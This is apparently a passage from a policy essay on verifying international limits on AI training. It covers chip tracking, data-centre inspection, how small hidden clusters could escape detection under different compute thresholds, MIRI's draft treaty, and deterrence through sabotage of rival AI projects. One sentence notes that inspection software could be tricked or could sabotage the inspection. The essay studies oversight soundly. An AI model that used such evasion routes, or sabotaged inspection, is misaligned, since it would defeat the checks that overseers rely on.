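An agreement to limit training would depend on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to make. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide this task into tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to control. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record every chip and follow it to the data centre that installs it. If that failed, governments could halt production.

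At a known data centre, inspectors would need to find out what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checks built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. A company might declare that it spent October answering customers' questions. Inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on chips they trusted and see whether the results matched. They could then compare all the declared work with the power readings, which show roughly how much computing the site did. A large gap would mean the company had run something it did not declare.

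Reruns would require code and data that firms guard closely, so each government would be giving its main rival's inspectors access to some of its most valuable technology. Software could reduce this exposure by examining the material and reporting only possible violations. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that both sides would have to trust the software, which might be tricked or even sabotage the inspection.

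#### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the hardest part. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest could be traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a hundred secret data centres with 10,000 chips each, though these chips aren't necessarily hidden.

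A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. In one study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records help less, because factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

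How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, from 10²⁴ operations in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. The following times assume that each chip works at 40% of its top speed.

| H100 chips on the site | How visible it is | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
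|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless someone disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to disguise, but not impossible | 7 hours | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ would be fairly easy to verify because anyone breaking it would need a site that is hard to hide. A lower limit of 10²⁴ would be safer if everyone obeyed it, but someone could break it in under a year with equipment the size of a shipping container.

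### What would escape inspection

The loose limit is the same as Aguirre's cap, and it would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year. If that continued, in two years 10,000 hidden chips could produce in about 11 months what would take them eight years today. The limit would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites.

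MIRI's researchers therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms, but compliance is much harder to check. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so researchers have to test them at scale, and inspectors are most likely to be watching the largest data centres. Inspectors there could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code, which would suggest that somebody had continued forbidden research.

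The rest of Scher's 28 methods are mostly ways of learning what people are doing, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors stationed inside companies, and interviews with researchers. These methods have some promise because, by his estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. A secret project would need some of these people, and any of them might reveal it.

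This advantage would disappear if AI systems did the research. A government with a capable model and a hidden data centre would not need to recruit anyone, and Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. This is an argument for reaching an agreement before AI can do most of the research.

Amodei's waiting period would also be hard to verify. It would let a developer sell a new model but not use it in capability research, and a power meter could not distinguish the two uses because both run on the same chips. Inspectors would have to examine what people asked the model and what it answered, perhaps with automatic classifiers, and would miss any copy running on chips they did not know about. An embedded evaluator could check the rule inside one willing company, but between two governments that distrust each other, a cap on large training runs would be far easier to verify than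 the waiting period. A shared capability limit, such as one based on perplexity, would require each country to submit its models for testing.

### What a treaty could contain

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site. Existing models would remain available.

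These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. The draft would allow up to twice as many unmonitored chips as Scher later said were enough to develop half of the innovations he discusses.

The treaty would remain in force until researchers had, for example, a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus on which methods worked. Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades. The draft would therefore make AI development worldwide depend on human control, with a potential delay much longer than Amodei's extra year or two. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty as an end goal that lacks political will so far, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. The US–China dialogue could be such a start.

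A council made up at first of the United States and China would govern the treaty. It would approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites and act only by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The draft would still let each country use satellites and other intelligence, but these are least effective at detecting small sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so, so even a right to inspections that cannot be blocked may not achieve much.

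### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, offers an alternative that does not depend on trust. They argue that no great power would let a rival get close to building a superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.

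They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and could escalate to bombing data centres. Knowing this, states would hesitate to rush towards superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrence already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities. They also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

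Deterrence could work even if negotiations failed, and the threat alone might persuade governments to accept inspections as the less damaging option. But deterrence requires states to notice a dangerous project in time. They could probably see a huge new data centre, but they could easily miss a better algorithm, or a model doing research on existing chips. The threat also gives developers a reason to hide and fortify their sites, which would make verification harder.

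Sabotage may not achieve much. A missile can destroy a building, but copies of the model's weights may exist elsewhere, so the attacker might gain only a few months while risking a war between nuclear powers. A misunderstanding could also start such a war, because governments that expected sabotage might mistake an accident like the one at Hugging Face for an attack.

MIRI's draft treaty also relies on force as a last resort, since its members could disrupt a project that ignored diplomacy and sanctions. But the members would have agreed in advance on what counted as a violation, whereas under pure deterrence each government would have to guess how far it could go.

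### Whether the nuclear treaty is a good model

Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft treaty on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Five of the NPT's 191 parties may keep nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire them, accept inspections and may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Similarly, the draft would forbid superintelligence but preserve access to safer AI.

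One common objection is that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can easily copy them. Scher concedes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave an obvious physical trace. Another objection is economic. States can give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but the frontier model that a treaty would forbid may also be the one that companies most want to sell.

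Critics also regard the NPT as unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. An AI agreement that preserved the American lead would invite the same complaint, and China has already made it. MIRI's draft avoids this problem between the United States and China by applying the same limits to both and giving each a veto, but every other country would have to accept rules it could not change.

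India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The world survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that it might not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work better than the NPT, which it imitates.

The best reply to the first objection is that advanced chips come from even fewer producers than nuclear material does. This is a good reason to expect controls on large training runs to work for some years, but it does not answer the point about copying. The reply to the record of failures depends on the agreement's purpose. A prohibition on superintelligence fails if one country successfully breaks it, but pacing only needs to delay the leading developers by a year or two, so it could tolerate some cheating as long as the cheats stayed behind the frontier.

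The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better precedent for pacing than the NPT. They limited two rivals that already had the weapons and did not trust each other. From the first agreement, in 1972, each side agreed not to interfere with the satellites and similar means the other used to check compliance. But START, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The United States and China would have to move much faster for an extra year or two to be of any use. This favours starting with a narrow agreement on what they can already verify, such as the largest training runs at data centres that both know about.
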